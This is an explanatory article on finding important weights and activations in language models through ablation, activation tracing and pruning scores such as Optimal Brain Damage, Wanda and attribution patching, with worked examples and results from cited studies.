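# Locating important model parameters by ablation and activation tracing

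## What a parameter is and what it means to remove one

Ablation and activation tracing are two methods for finding which parts of a trained neural network matter to its behaviour. In ablation, a researcher deletes part of the network, or overwrites it with some other value, and measures how much worse the network performs. In activation tracing, a researcher notices an unusually large number while the network is running and traces it back to the layer, and sometimes to the single stored number, that produced it. People use both methods to shrink models without breaking them and to understand how they work.

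The part removed can be as large as a whole layer or as small as one of a language model's billions of numbers. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models whose smallest member, Llama 7B, has 6.7 billion of these numbers. Llama 7B is old and small by the standards of 2026, but it makes a good running example because Meta AI released it to researchers, who have since studied its internals in some detail.

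### Weights, activations and one removal by hand

A parameter, or weight, is a number learned during training and fixed afterwards, whatever text the model is given. An activation is a number the model computes while turning a particular input into an output, so it changes with the text.

Most weights sit in matrices. A matrix takes in a list of activations (a vector) and turns it into another list. Here is about the smallest case worth looking at, a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

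first output = 2 × first input − 1 × second input

second output = 0.5 × first input + 3 × second input

The four weights form a two-by-two grid, with (2, −1) in the top row and (0.5, 3) in the bottom row. Each row produces one output, and each column multiplies one input. For the input (4, 1), the layer returns (7, 5).

Changing the top-left weight from 2 to 0 is an ablation. The same input now gives (−1, 5). The first output has dropped by 8, and the second is unchanged because it does not depend on that weight.

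Removing or pruning a single weight usually means setting its entry in the matrix to zero. The matrix stays the same size, but multiplying by zero cuts the connection.

How much removing a weight changes the output depends on the input. With the input (0.1, 1) instead of (4, 1), the intact layer returns (−0.8, 3.05) and the ablated layer returns (−1, 3.05), so deleting the same weight lowers the first output by only 0.2. Removing a weight subtracts the weight times its input activation. A large weight therefore has little effect if its input activations are always tiny, so we can't judge a weight's importance by its size alone.

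Removing an activation leaves all four weights unchanged and sets the activation to zero instead. If the input is (4, 1) and its first entry is set to zero, the output becomes (−1, 3). This time both outputs change, because the first entry feeds both.

### A chain of blocks that add

Llama and nearly all other current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In Llama 7B that vector has 4,096 numbers. It then goes through a long chain of blocks, and each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back on:

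h(next) = h + F(h)

Here h is the vector before the block and F(h) is the block's output. The running vector is called the residual stream, and each of its 4,096 positions is called a channel. Llama 7B has 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, so there are 64 additions in a row. After the last addition, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

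The plus sign matters for tracing because whatever one layer adds stays until another layer removes it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Suppose a channel starts at 0.2, an early block adds 900 to it, and the next thirty blocks add small numbers such as 1.5, −0.7 and 2. The channel still holds about 900 at the end, because nothing in the chain makes a value fade. A later block would have to add roughly −900 to remove it. So a huge number in layer 20 may well have come from layer 2, and a researcher can find its source by looking for the block where it first appears.

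No channel has a special role in this arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues point out that, leaving normalisation aside, rotating the whole space along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would not change the model's behaviour. In trained models, however, the most extreme values occur in a few fixed channels, and tracing starts with these massive activations.

The equation above omits the RMS normalisation that Llama applies to each block's input. This divides every channel by the root mean square of all the channels (the square root of the average of their squares), then multiplies each by a learned gain. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed it as a less compute-intensive version of an older method. Its main property is that the output doesn't depend on the input's overall scale. With the gains at 1, for example, the vectors (3, 4) and (30,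 40) both become about (0.85, 1.13). The stream itself is not normalised, so the full equation is h(next) = h + F(RMSNorm(h)).

RMS normalisation divides every channel by a number computed from all of them, so removing or changing one channel also changes what the next block receives from the others. Most models people study have this step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen as using it.

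An attention block consists of several parallel heads, 32 of them in Llama 7B. For each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, averages vectors computed from those tokens in the same proportions, and adds the result to the token's residual stream. This is how information gets from one token to another. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads' outputs add up, so removing a head means dropping one term from a sum.

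### The feed-forward block and the address of a single weight

The feed-forward block handles each token separately. Write x for the normalised vector that goes in. The block then computes

F(x) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

which looks worse than it is. It has these steps:

1. W_gate and W_up are two matrices of the same shape. Each one turns the 4,096 numbers in x into a longer list, which has 11,008 numbers according to the default settings for a Llama-7B-style model in Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation.
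2. SiLU is a fixed curve, SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), and every number in the first list goes through it separately. Large positive numbers come out almost unchanged and large negative ones come out close to zero. For example, 5 becomes 4.97 and −5 becomes −0.03.
3. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The result is 11,008 hidden units, each the product of two numbers, and the SiLU side works as a gate that can shut a unit almost completely.
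4. W_down, the down-projection, turns the 11,008 hidden units back into 4,096 numbers, and the block adds these to the residual stream.

The older design had two matrices and no gate. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several gated versions, including this one (SwiGLU), while keeping the total number of parameters constant. He found that they predicted missing text somewhat better than the older design, but had no explanation for the improvement. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU.

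Most of a model's weights are in these blocks. In Llama 7B, each layer's block has three matrices of 4,096 by 11,008, or 135 million weights. Over 32 layers that comes to 4.3 billion, nearly two thirds of the model. Course material from Tsinghua University gives a count of 5.64 billion for the newer Llama-3 8B, which is an even larger share.

In some models, each layer has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Removing an expert directly affects only the tokens that the router would have sent to it.

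Finding one weight in W_down works just as in the two-by-two example, with a bigger grid. The matrix has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, about 45 million entries. Row j makes channel j of the output and column k belongs to hidden unit k. If u is the list of hidden units, then

output channel j = W(j, 1) × u(1) + W(j, 2) × u(2) + … + W(j, 11008) × u(11008)

and the single weight W(j, k) connects one hidden unit to one channel.

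For example, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places one well-known weight in Llama 7B at position (3968, 7003) in the down-projection matrix of layer 2, which is the third layer because the code counts from zero. The first number is the row, since PyTorch's documentation for *Linear* gives the shape of a weight matrix as outputs by inputs. The matrix also has only 4,096 rows, so 7003 must be the column. One of the paper's figure captions swaps the two. The weight connects hidden unit 7003 to channel 3968.

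Setting W(3968, 7003) to zero removes the term W(3968, 7003) × u(7003) from channel 3968 of the block's output for every token. The other 4,095 channels of that output are unchanged. Any other errors in the model arise in later computations that depend on channel 3968.

### Perplexity

Researchers usually measure the damage to a language model with perplexity, a score of how badly the model predicts a piece of real text. At each position, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p over all positions in the text. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

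A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. If it gave the right token a probability of 1/8 every time, the average of −ln p would be 2.08, and e to the power of 2.08 is 8. Because perplexity is an average, a model can get the same score when it is more certain about some tokens than others. For example, the perplexity is also 8 if the model gives the right token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64 in three predictions.

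Designers care about differences in perplexity as small as the one between the ungated ReLU block and SwiGLU. After full pre-training, the two scored about 5.3 and 5.1 on Shazeer's gap-filling task, converted from the log-perplexities he reports.

The score depends on the text as well as the model. Yu and colleagues measured scores of 5.67 on the Wiki-2 test set and 7.08 on C4, a collection of web pages, for the intact Llama 7B. The score also depends on how the model splits text into tokens. The informative result of an ablation is therefore the change in the same model's score on the same text before and after the removal.

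### Three questions that all get called importance

Claims that a parameter is "important" conflate what happens when it is removed, how much it contributes while in place, and whether a model needs such a parameter at all to do the same task. These three questions can have different answers. For example, a stone arch falls if its keystone is removed, but this doesn't show how much of the load the keystone was carrying or whether a bridge needs one, since a beam bridge can cross the same river without a keystone.

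Ablation directly tests whether a trained model fails without a given part. When Yu and colleagues set that one weight in Llama 7B to zero, perplexity on Wiki-2 rose from 5.67 to 1,211, so the model clearly depends on it. It is less clear from this result what the weight does. A model might collapse because the missing part performed an essential function, or because every later layer had adapted during training to a value that is now gone.

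To measure how much a part contributes to one behaviour, the researcher has to name the behaviour first, and average perplexity is often the wrong measure. Elhage and colleagues describe a path that runs straight from a token's vector to the output scores without going through any block. It can only affect which token tends to follow which, and it seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". If a part matters for one token in every thousand, and removing it cuts the probability of the right answer there from 1/2 to 1/1000, perplexity over the whole text would rise only from 8 to about 8.05. Anyone looking only at the average would probably call the part useless, even though that one behaviour depends almost entirely on it. The drop in performance after a removal can also understate a part's contribution, because other components sometimes partly compensate (self-repair).

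Finding out whether a model could do a task without a particular part requires training a new model without it. Removing the part from a finished network can't answer this, because that network learned with the part in place. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one design choice at a time. Their baseline developed activations as large as 3,818 and reached a perplexity of 10.1. When they replaced the normalisation step with a function that squashes each channel separately, the largest activation was 153 and the perplexity was 10.0. A model can apparently do without the very large values if it is trained without them from the start. However, these models were trained on only 100 billion tokens, compared with a trillion for Llama 7B, and a difference might still appear with longer training.

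## Setting up an ablation: what to remove, what to put in its place, what to measure

The drop in performance after an ablation depends on how much of the network the researcher removes, what value replaces it, how they score the ablated model and what they compare the score with. Two people can ablate the same part of the same model and disagree about whether it matters because they made one of these choices differently.

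### How much to remove

Ablations usually target a single weight, a neuron (one hidden unit of a feed-forward block), an attention head, an expert or a whole layer. These units differ greatly in size. In Llama 7B, a neuron has 12,288 weights (its row in W_gate, its row in W_up and its column in W_down), a head has about 2 million and a layer has about 200 million.

A result for one unit of ablation, such as a neuron, may not hold for another, such as a single connection. Setting column 7003 of a down-projection to zero removes neuron 7003, because the neuron's value then reaches no channel. This cuts 4,096 connections at once, so if the model breaks, the researcher knows that something in the column matters, but not whether it is one connection or hundreds of them together.

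A unit that contains a vital weight is usually vital too, but not always, because contributions have signs and can cancel. Suppose two neurons add 10 and −10 to the same channel. Removing either one shifts the channel by 10, and removing both changes nothing. Cancellation is common in practice. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured how far each neuron and each attention channel pushes the score of the predicted token up or down. Across eighteen models, the total push against the token was a median of seven times the net push towards it.

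Removing more of a model doesn't always do more visible damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set random fractions of whole weight matrices to zero, mostly in models with about a billion parameters. In a model with 7 billion, ablating a single layer produced no language symptoms they could detect. But Yu and colleagues broke Llama 7B by removing one weight. The two studies measured damage differently, so they don't contradict each other, but the location of a removed part can matter far more than its size.

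The choice of unit can also change the conclusion about a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) looked for the circuits behind six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, once with heads and whole feed-forward blocks as the units and once with neurons. A task's circuit was the set of units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the task's examples.

With heads and blocks, the circuits were stable, covering a median of 88.6% of the top-ranked units on any one example. But they weren't specific to their tasks, because zeroing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. With neurons, that difference was 29.4 points, but the shared circuit covered only 3.9% of the top-ranked units on a single example. The tasks would therefore appear to share most of their machinery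 to someone working with blocks, but almost none to someone working with neurons.

The result of ablating an expert also depends heavily on the test text. If the router sends an expert mostly computer code, a test on English prose will make the expert look useless.

### What to put in its place

The next step of the computation needs a number, so "removing" an activation always means giving it some other value. Researchers use these:

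| Replacement value | What goes in | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every input | What happens if the part contributes nothing at all? |
| Mean | The part's average over a dataset | What happens if the part keeps its usual output but stops responding to the input? |
| Resampled | The part's value on another input, drawn at random | What happens if the part responds to the wrong input? |
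| Counterfactual | The part's value on a matched input that differs in one relevant detail | Does the part carry that detail? |
| Optimised constant | The one fixed value that does the least damage | How well can the rest of the model do with no information from the part? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and a deviation that depends on the input. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with its mean removes only the deviation. Suppose a head writes 49 or 51 to some channel, depending on the text, with an average of 50. Zeroing the output lowers the channel by about 50 every time, while using the mean changes it by 1. If zeroing ruins the model and using the mean does no harm, later layers need a value near 50 in that channel, but it doesn't matter whether that value is 49 or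 51.

If a channel always held about 50 during training, the later layers' weights were fitted to inputs with that value. A zero there is outside the range they were trained on, so it doesn't work as a neutral "nothing". Part of the damage from setting the channel to zero may therefore come from the unusual value rather than from the loss of the part.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value, either because it resembles a different input or because it conflicts with the other activations in a way that never happened in training. Zero, the mean and a resampled value all delete the same information, since none of them depends on the current input, so any difference in the damage they do must come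 from spoofing.

Their remedy is optimal ablation, which replaces the part A with the constant that keeps the model closest to its original predictions:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over inputs x

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction for input x, M(x, a) is its prediction with A fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. The true optimum can't do more damage than zero or the mean, because both are among the constants it is chosen from. It can't do more damage than resampling either, because resampling picks a constant at random, and a random pick does at least as much damage on average as the best constant.

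They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model OpenAI released in 2019, with the indirect object identification task. The model is given text such as "Anna and Tom walked into the café, and Tom handed the menu to" and should continue with "Anna". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. So for a typical part, nearly nine tenths of the apparent importance under zero ablation was spoofing.

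The optimised constant depends on the task used to fit it, and it gives a lower bound on the damage but doesn't describe what the part does. It also doesn't guarantee that the ablated model behaves like the original in detail. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of whether circuits make the same mistakes as the full model when optimised constants replace everything outside them. Agreement improved for some circuits on a code-documentation task, but large gaps remained on the names task.

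The mean can also be a value that the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the other half has a mean of 5. A resampled value is always one that the neuron really takes, though it may not fit the rest of the current input. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges such objections but uses the mean anyway. It reports that a stricter test, which requires that any part called irrelevant could take any value it had during pretraining without harm, is much harder to satisfy.

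### Four activations in LLaMA2-7B

The difference between replacing activations with zero and with their mean is clearest in the experiments Sun, Chen and colleagues report in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four massive activations at a time, in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The two largest averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 over 100 sequences, while a typical activation was about 0.2. The researchers overwrote the massive activations with either zero or their mean, only at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as normal. They did the same in LLaMA2-13B, which has two massive activations.

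| Model | Massive activations | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | PG-19 perplexity | Mean accuracy, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
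| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

RMS normalisation is one reason to expect problems from setting activations to zero. Suppose a token has 2,557 in one channel, −1,507 in another and small numbers in the other 4,094. The root mean square of all the channels is about 46, so an ordinary value of 0.2 reaches the next block as roughly 0.004 (leaving out the learned gains). If the two large values are set to zero and the root mean square of the rest is, for illustration, 0.5, the same 0.2 reaches the next block as 0.4. That is nearly a hundred times larger, and every other remaining value in the token's vector grows by the same factor, so changing two numbers changes the next block's entire input.

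The zero result shows that the later layers depend on large values in those positions, but not that the massive activations carry information about the text. The mean result is good evidence that they carry none that the model needs. The largest one varied between sequences with a standard deviation of 141, so fixing it at its mean shifted it by hundreds of times the size of a typical activation, yet WikiText perplexity stayed the same to two decimal places. Sun and colleagues conclude that these activations work as biases, constants that the model adds whatever the input.

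As a control, zeroing an equal number of activations of about median magnitude did not lower performance, so LLaMA2 does not collapse whenever a few activations are zeroed. The control leaves open whether any equally large change would have broken the model, because setting 0.2 to zero is a far smaller change than setting 2,557 to zero. A stricter control would match the size of the change, for instance by adding a few thousand to an ordinary channel.

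### When the choice matters less

A similar pattern turned up in image models. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) examines registers, extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the picture. In a small version of DINOv3, zeroing the registers cut image classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their means gave 62.1%, and replacing them with random noise of matching mean and variance, or shuffling them between images, gave 62.0%. The model needed plausible registers, but they didn't have to come from the image it was classifying.

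Parodi and colleagues also replaced the CLS token, which holds a summary of the image, with its mean. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes and the same as zeroing the token gave. So mean replacement does lower accuracy when the model depends on a token's specific content.

In other experiments, the replacement value hardly affected the conclusion. Li and Subramani repeated their zero ablations with means and found that the two sets of accuracy drops had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and blocks and 0.86 for neurons. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), a study of factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first feed-forward block ranked as most important whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a swapped value, although the size of the effect varied.

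Rankings are not always so stable, however. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports how well the damage from removing each head alone identifies GPT-2 small's backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.603 when the removed values were replaced with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), some low-compute, gradient-based estimates of importance did well with swapped values but much worse with zeros.

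By 2024, guides to swapping activations between inputs already recommended resampled values over zeros, according to Parodi and colleagues. Zeros can still be useful. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation of either of two groups of heads lowered benchmark performance from about 60 to about 50, so it didn't distinguish the groups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat zero, the mean and resampled values as uncalibrated points on a single scale of signal strength, which would explain why their results only sometimes agree. It is sensible to run at least two of these ablations. If setting a part's output to zero lowers performance but replacing it with the mean doesn't, the part matters as a constant, and any claim about what it computes from the text needs other evidence.

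The question of what value to substitute comes up less often for single weights, because setting a weight to zero cuts the connection. Roll and colleagues still repeated their experiments with weights set to averages and got qualitatively similar results.

### What to measure

Perplexity takes little compute and covers every token in a text, but its average hides damage to rare behaviours. Multiple-choice accuracy is easier to interpret, provided the reader knows what score guessing would produce. Three of the five tasks in the LLaMA2 experiment offer two options and the other two mostly offer four, so guessing would average about 40%. The ablated model's 36.75% is therefore no better than chance, and does not mean that the model kept half of its original ability. A model can also keep its multiple-choice scores when it can no longer write coherent text.

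Letting a damaged model write freely shows how it fails. Roll and colleagues had their damaged models answer 20 prompts with up to 80 tokens each, and used another language model to check the answers for 21 symptoms adapted from tests for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after damage to feed-forward matrices and in 56.8% after damage to attention matrices. The rates were similar, but feed-forward damage led more often to vague, repetitive or off-topic text, and attention damage did more harm to fluency and word forms. This method's results depend on the scorer, and Roll and colleagues found that the details for individual symptoms changed with it.

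A logit margin is the most targeted of these measures. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before the scores are converted to probabilities, and the margin is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. For the café sentence, the margin is the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom". A margin of zero means the two names are equally probable, and a negative margin means "Tom" is more probable.

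Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, used this margin alongside perplexity. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of GPT-2's heads or neurons, either by weight magnitude or at random, without any retraining. These are some of their results, with perplexity on simple children's stories and the other columns on 300 sentences of the names task:

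| Removed | Perplexity | Mean margin | Right name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 2.94 | 94.8% |
| 30% of heads, by magnitude | 23.4 | 0.20 | 51.4% |
| 30% of neurons, by magnitude | 74.6 | −2.48 | 17.7% |
| 30% of heads, at random | 140.1 | −0.71 | 36.4% |
| 70% of neurons, by magnitude | 18,934 | −0.69 | 42.2% |

The model that lost 30% of its neurons, chosen by magnitude, had lower perplexity than the one that lost 30% of its heads at random, but it did much worse on the names task. The neuron-pruned model picked the right name 17.7% of the time, whereas a model that had only lost the ability to do the task would pick it about half the time. Its margin of −2.48 corresponds to the wrong name being about 12 times as probable as the right one. The heads that normally copy the right name were still there, but they were copying the wrong one. One gave 65% of its attention to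 the wrong name and 5% to the right one.

Removing 70% of the neurons raised perplexity to 18,934 and accuracy to 42.2%. Accuracy rose because the model was too damaged to give wrong answers consistently, not because it had recovered.

The study shows that perplexity can put two damaged models in the wrong order for a particular task. It doesn't show that perplexity can miss the damage altogether, since 74.6 is more than six times the intact model's score. The evidence comes from one small model and one random seed. The explanation is less reliable than the measurements because it conflicts with the methods section. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say there that they removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, but their account of why the model picks the wrong name assumes that they removed those with the largest.

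### What to compare it with

Removing almost anything does some damage, so a drop means little without a comparison. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of the same number and type of units, drawn from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 90%, removing the random set leaves 80% and removing the circuit leaves 35%, the necessity is 0.5. For circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks, the average necessity was 0.56 with zero ablation and 0.59 with mean ablation. The random set should match the circuit's component types because a feed-forward block in Llama 7B has about 64 times as many weights as a head. Removing a random set made up mostly of heads would remove far too few weights for a fair comparison with a circuit that has many blocks.

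Random removals also need to match the targeted ones in location. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's random pruning removed the same share of units from every layer, whereas their magnitude pruning removed the lowest-ranked units from anywhere in the model. A difference in results between the two could partly reflect which layers lost the most units. For a single weight, the natural comparison is with other weights of similar magnitude in the same matrix.

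A random control doesn't show whether a part matters for one task or for everything, so Li and Subramani also tried each task's circuit on the other tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check on Qwen2.5-32B. Zeroing the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores for a domain cut accuracy in that domain by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the domain. The comparison across domains gave drops of only 0.6 to 0.7 points.

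The last safeguard is to repeat the experiment with different prompts and, if anything is random, different seeds. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the scores for finding backup heads had a standard deviation of at most 0.018 across four sets of prompts. This is much smaller than the 0.15 gap between zero and mean ablation, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the gap.

Oskin's results show how testing on too few predictions can mislead. He kept one set of components, replaced all the others and counted how often the model still produced the same token. On 28 predictions, a set chosen by tracing which components feed which preserved the token 54% of the time, compared with 32% for a set of the same size taken from a simple ranking. On 150 predictions, the ranked set did better, with 65% to the traced set's 60%. He estimates that the margin of error for these percentages is about 19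 points either way with 28 predictions and 8 points with 150.

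## Ranking parameters without removing each one

Removing every weight in turn would take too long. If one run of the model on a short text takes 10 milliseconds, testing each of 7 billion weights on just one text takes 70 million seconds, or a little over two years. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla considered this approach too laborious, though their network had only about 2,600 parameters.

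Researchers compute an importance score for each weight, which estimates how much damage removing it would do. They can shrink a model by deleting the weights with the lowest scores. They can also search for vital weights by ablating only the few with the highest scores, but this works only if the vital weights score highly.

### Slope and curvature

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p from the perplexity formula, and it depends on every weight. Many scores estimate how the loss responds to a change in one weight by using a Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's value nearby from its derivatives at the current point. If a weight changes by d, then

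change in loss ≈ g × d + ½ × h × d²

Here g, the gradient, is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and h is the curvature, or how quickly the slope itself changes. Deleting a weight w means changing it by −w, so

change in loss from deleting w ≈ −g × w + ½ × h × w²

The first-order score keeps only the first term and drops its sign, which gives |g × w|. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores 0.1. The expansion predicts that deleting the weight will raise the loss by 0.1 and perplexity by about 11%. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, finds g for every weight in one backward pass, so scoring 7 billion weights takes little longer than scoring one. *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models* (Wang, Dai and Sui, 2024) applied this score to Llama-2-7B.

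A first-order score can miss an important weight because training moves the weights towards a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. Suppose the loss depends on one weight w as 3 × (w − 0.5)², and training has found the best value, 0.5. The gradient and the first-order score are both 0, but deleting the weight by setting it to 0 raises the loss from 0 to 0.75.

Le Cun and colleagues used the second term instead. They call their score the saliency:

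saliency = ½ × h × w²

In the example the curvature is 6, so the saliency is ½ × 6 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is exact because this loss is a parabola. For a real network, the method assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss stays close to a parabola all the way from w to 0, and that deleting several weights raises the loss by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone. The last assumption avoids most of the computation, because the interactions between pairs of weights, over 6 million numbers, can be ignored. Computing the remaining curvatures took about as much computation as the gradient.

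"Optimal Brain Damage" tested its saliency ranking on a network that read handwritten zip code digits. Deleting weights in order of saliency, lowest first, raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same graph. The summed saliencies also predicted the actual error well for the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the network. After that the predictions became less accurate, partly because interactions between weights mattered more and partly because the deletions included larger weights, for which a parabola approximates the change in error less well.

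People still use first-order scores even though the average gradient is zero at a minimum. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, gives the usual justification that the gradient still varies between examples. If a weight's gradient is 2 on one text and −2 on another, the average is 0 but the average absolute value is 2. A score that takes the absolute value for each text before averaging therefore doesn't vanish at a minimum. However, it measures how sensitive individual predictions are to the weight, not how much the average loss would rise if the weight were removed. It can still work well in practice. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports significant agreement between a first-order score and the true importance of neurons.

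### What Optimal Brain Surgeon adds

A few years after Optimal Brain Damage, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, reported strong interactions between weights in every problem they had tried. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, takes these into account and adjusts all the other weights when it deletes one. If H is the full table of curvatures, with an entry for every pair of weights, and H⁻¹ is its inverse, then

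saliency of weight q = w(q)² / (2 × [H⁻¹](q, q))

For example, suppose two weights do nearly the same job. Both equal 1, and H has rows (2, 1.8) and (1.8, 2). Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a saliency of ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each 0.19, because it raises the surviving weight from 1 to 1.9, which offsets most of the increase in loss. Deleting both weights raises the loss by 3.8, nearly double the sum of their Optimal Brain Damage saliencies, which is 2.

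Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a nine-weight network that computes exclusive-or, which means it should respond when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage saliency, left a network that could not relearn the task. Optimal Brain Surgeon chose a different weight, adjusted the rest and kept the error at zero. When they repeated the training from other starting points, the two older methods sometimes chose the correct weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

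These results are about which weights a network can learn to do without. But an ablation leaves the other weights unchanged, so in the two-weight example the correct prediction for deleting one weight is 1, and 0.19 is far too low. The full table is also impractically large for a language model. For Llama 7B, it would have about 45 billion billion entries.

### Magnitude and Wanda

The simplest score is a weight's magnitude, |w|. As Hassibi and Stork point out, ranking by magnitude amounts to assuming that the curvature is the same for every weight and that weights don't interact. But a weight's effect also depends on its input activation, and some inputs are thousands of times larger than others.

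Wanda, which *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced, corrects for this by multiplying the two:

Wanda score = |w| × ‖x‖

The researcher finds ‖x‖, the norm of the weight's input, by running a small sample of text (the calibration set) through the intact model, squaring the input activation at every token, adding up the squares and taking the square root. This requires no gradients. Wanda multiplies the weight's absolute value by this norm, so a weight of 0.9 with an input norm of 0.1 scores 0.09, while a weight of 0.3 with an input norm of 100 scores 30. The second weight is a third the size of the first, but its Wanda score is over 300 times as high.

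A weight's Wanda score measures how much deleting that weight changes the layer's output. Deleting it changes the output by w × x at each token, and the squares of these changes add up to w² × ‖x‖², the square of the score. For a single weight this is exact, because the layer is linear. The score doesn't take into account whether later layers dampen or amplify the change. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradient information to the score.

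Wanda also compares a weight only with the others that feed the same output. This suits pruning, which aims to remove weights from every row of a matrix, but a search for the most important weight in a whole model has to compare weights across rows and layers. The size of the change a weight causes is not enough for that comparison, because a change of 30 may be trivial in a channel with a value of 2,500 but ruinous in one with a value of 0.2.

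How much Wanda improves on magnitude depends on the model. When Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed half the weights of Llama 3.2 1B in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, its perplexity rose from 17.7 to 53.1 with Wanda and to 2,583 with magnitude. But Wanda did worse than magnitude on Gemma 3 1B when they removed 20%, 30% or 40% of the weights, according to their table, although they write that Wanda did better across all their models. At 20%, Gemma's perplexity rose from 64 to 286 with Wanda and to 94 with magnitude. The comparison is also confounded, because they applied magnitude pruning across the whole model and Wanda row by row.

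### Attribution patching

The same first-order idea works for activations. Activation patching gives a part of the model the value it would have on a different input (the counterfactual replacement described earlier) and measures the change in some score M, such as a logit margin. This takes one run per part and prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the two quantities as

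true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = (gradient of M with respect to a) × δ

where a is the activation and δ is the change that the patch makes to it. If a neuron is at 2 on one input and 5 on the other, and the gradient is −0.4, the estimate is −0.4 × 3 = −1.2. For an attention head, whose output is a list of numbers, the products for all the entries add up to one estimate.

Setting δ = −a estimates the effect of zero ablation, and the estimate has the same form as the first-order score for a weight. *Weight Patching* (2026) applies the expansion to both activations and weights, using the difference between a weight's values before and after further training as the change in that weight.

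The leading error in attribution patching is again the curvature term, which is ½ × h × δ² when a is a single number. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network reacting to the patch. A neuron's own curvature had almost no correlation with it (0.04), and correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them worse.

### Large steps and flat regions

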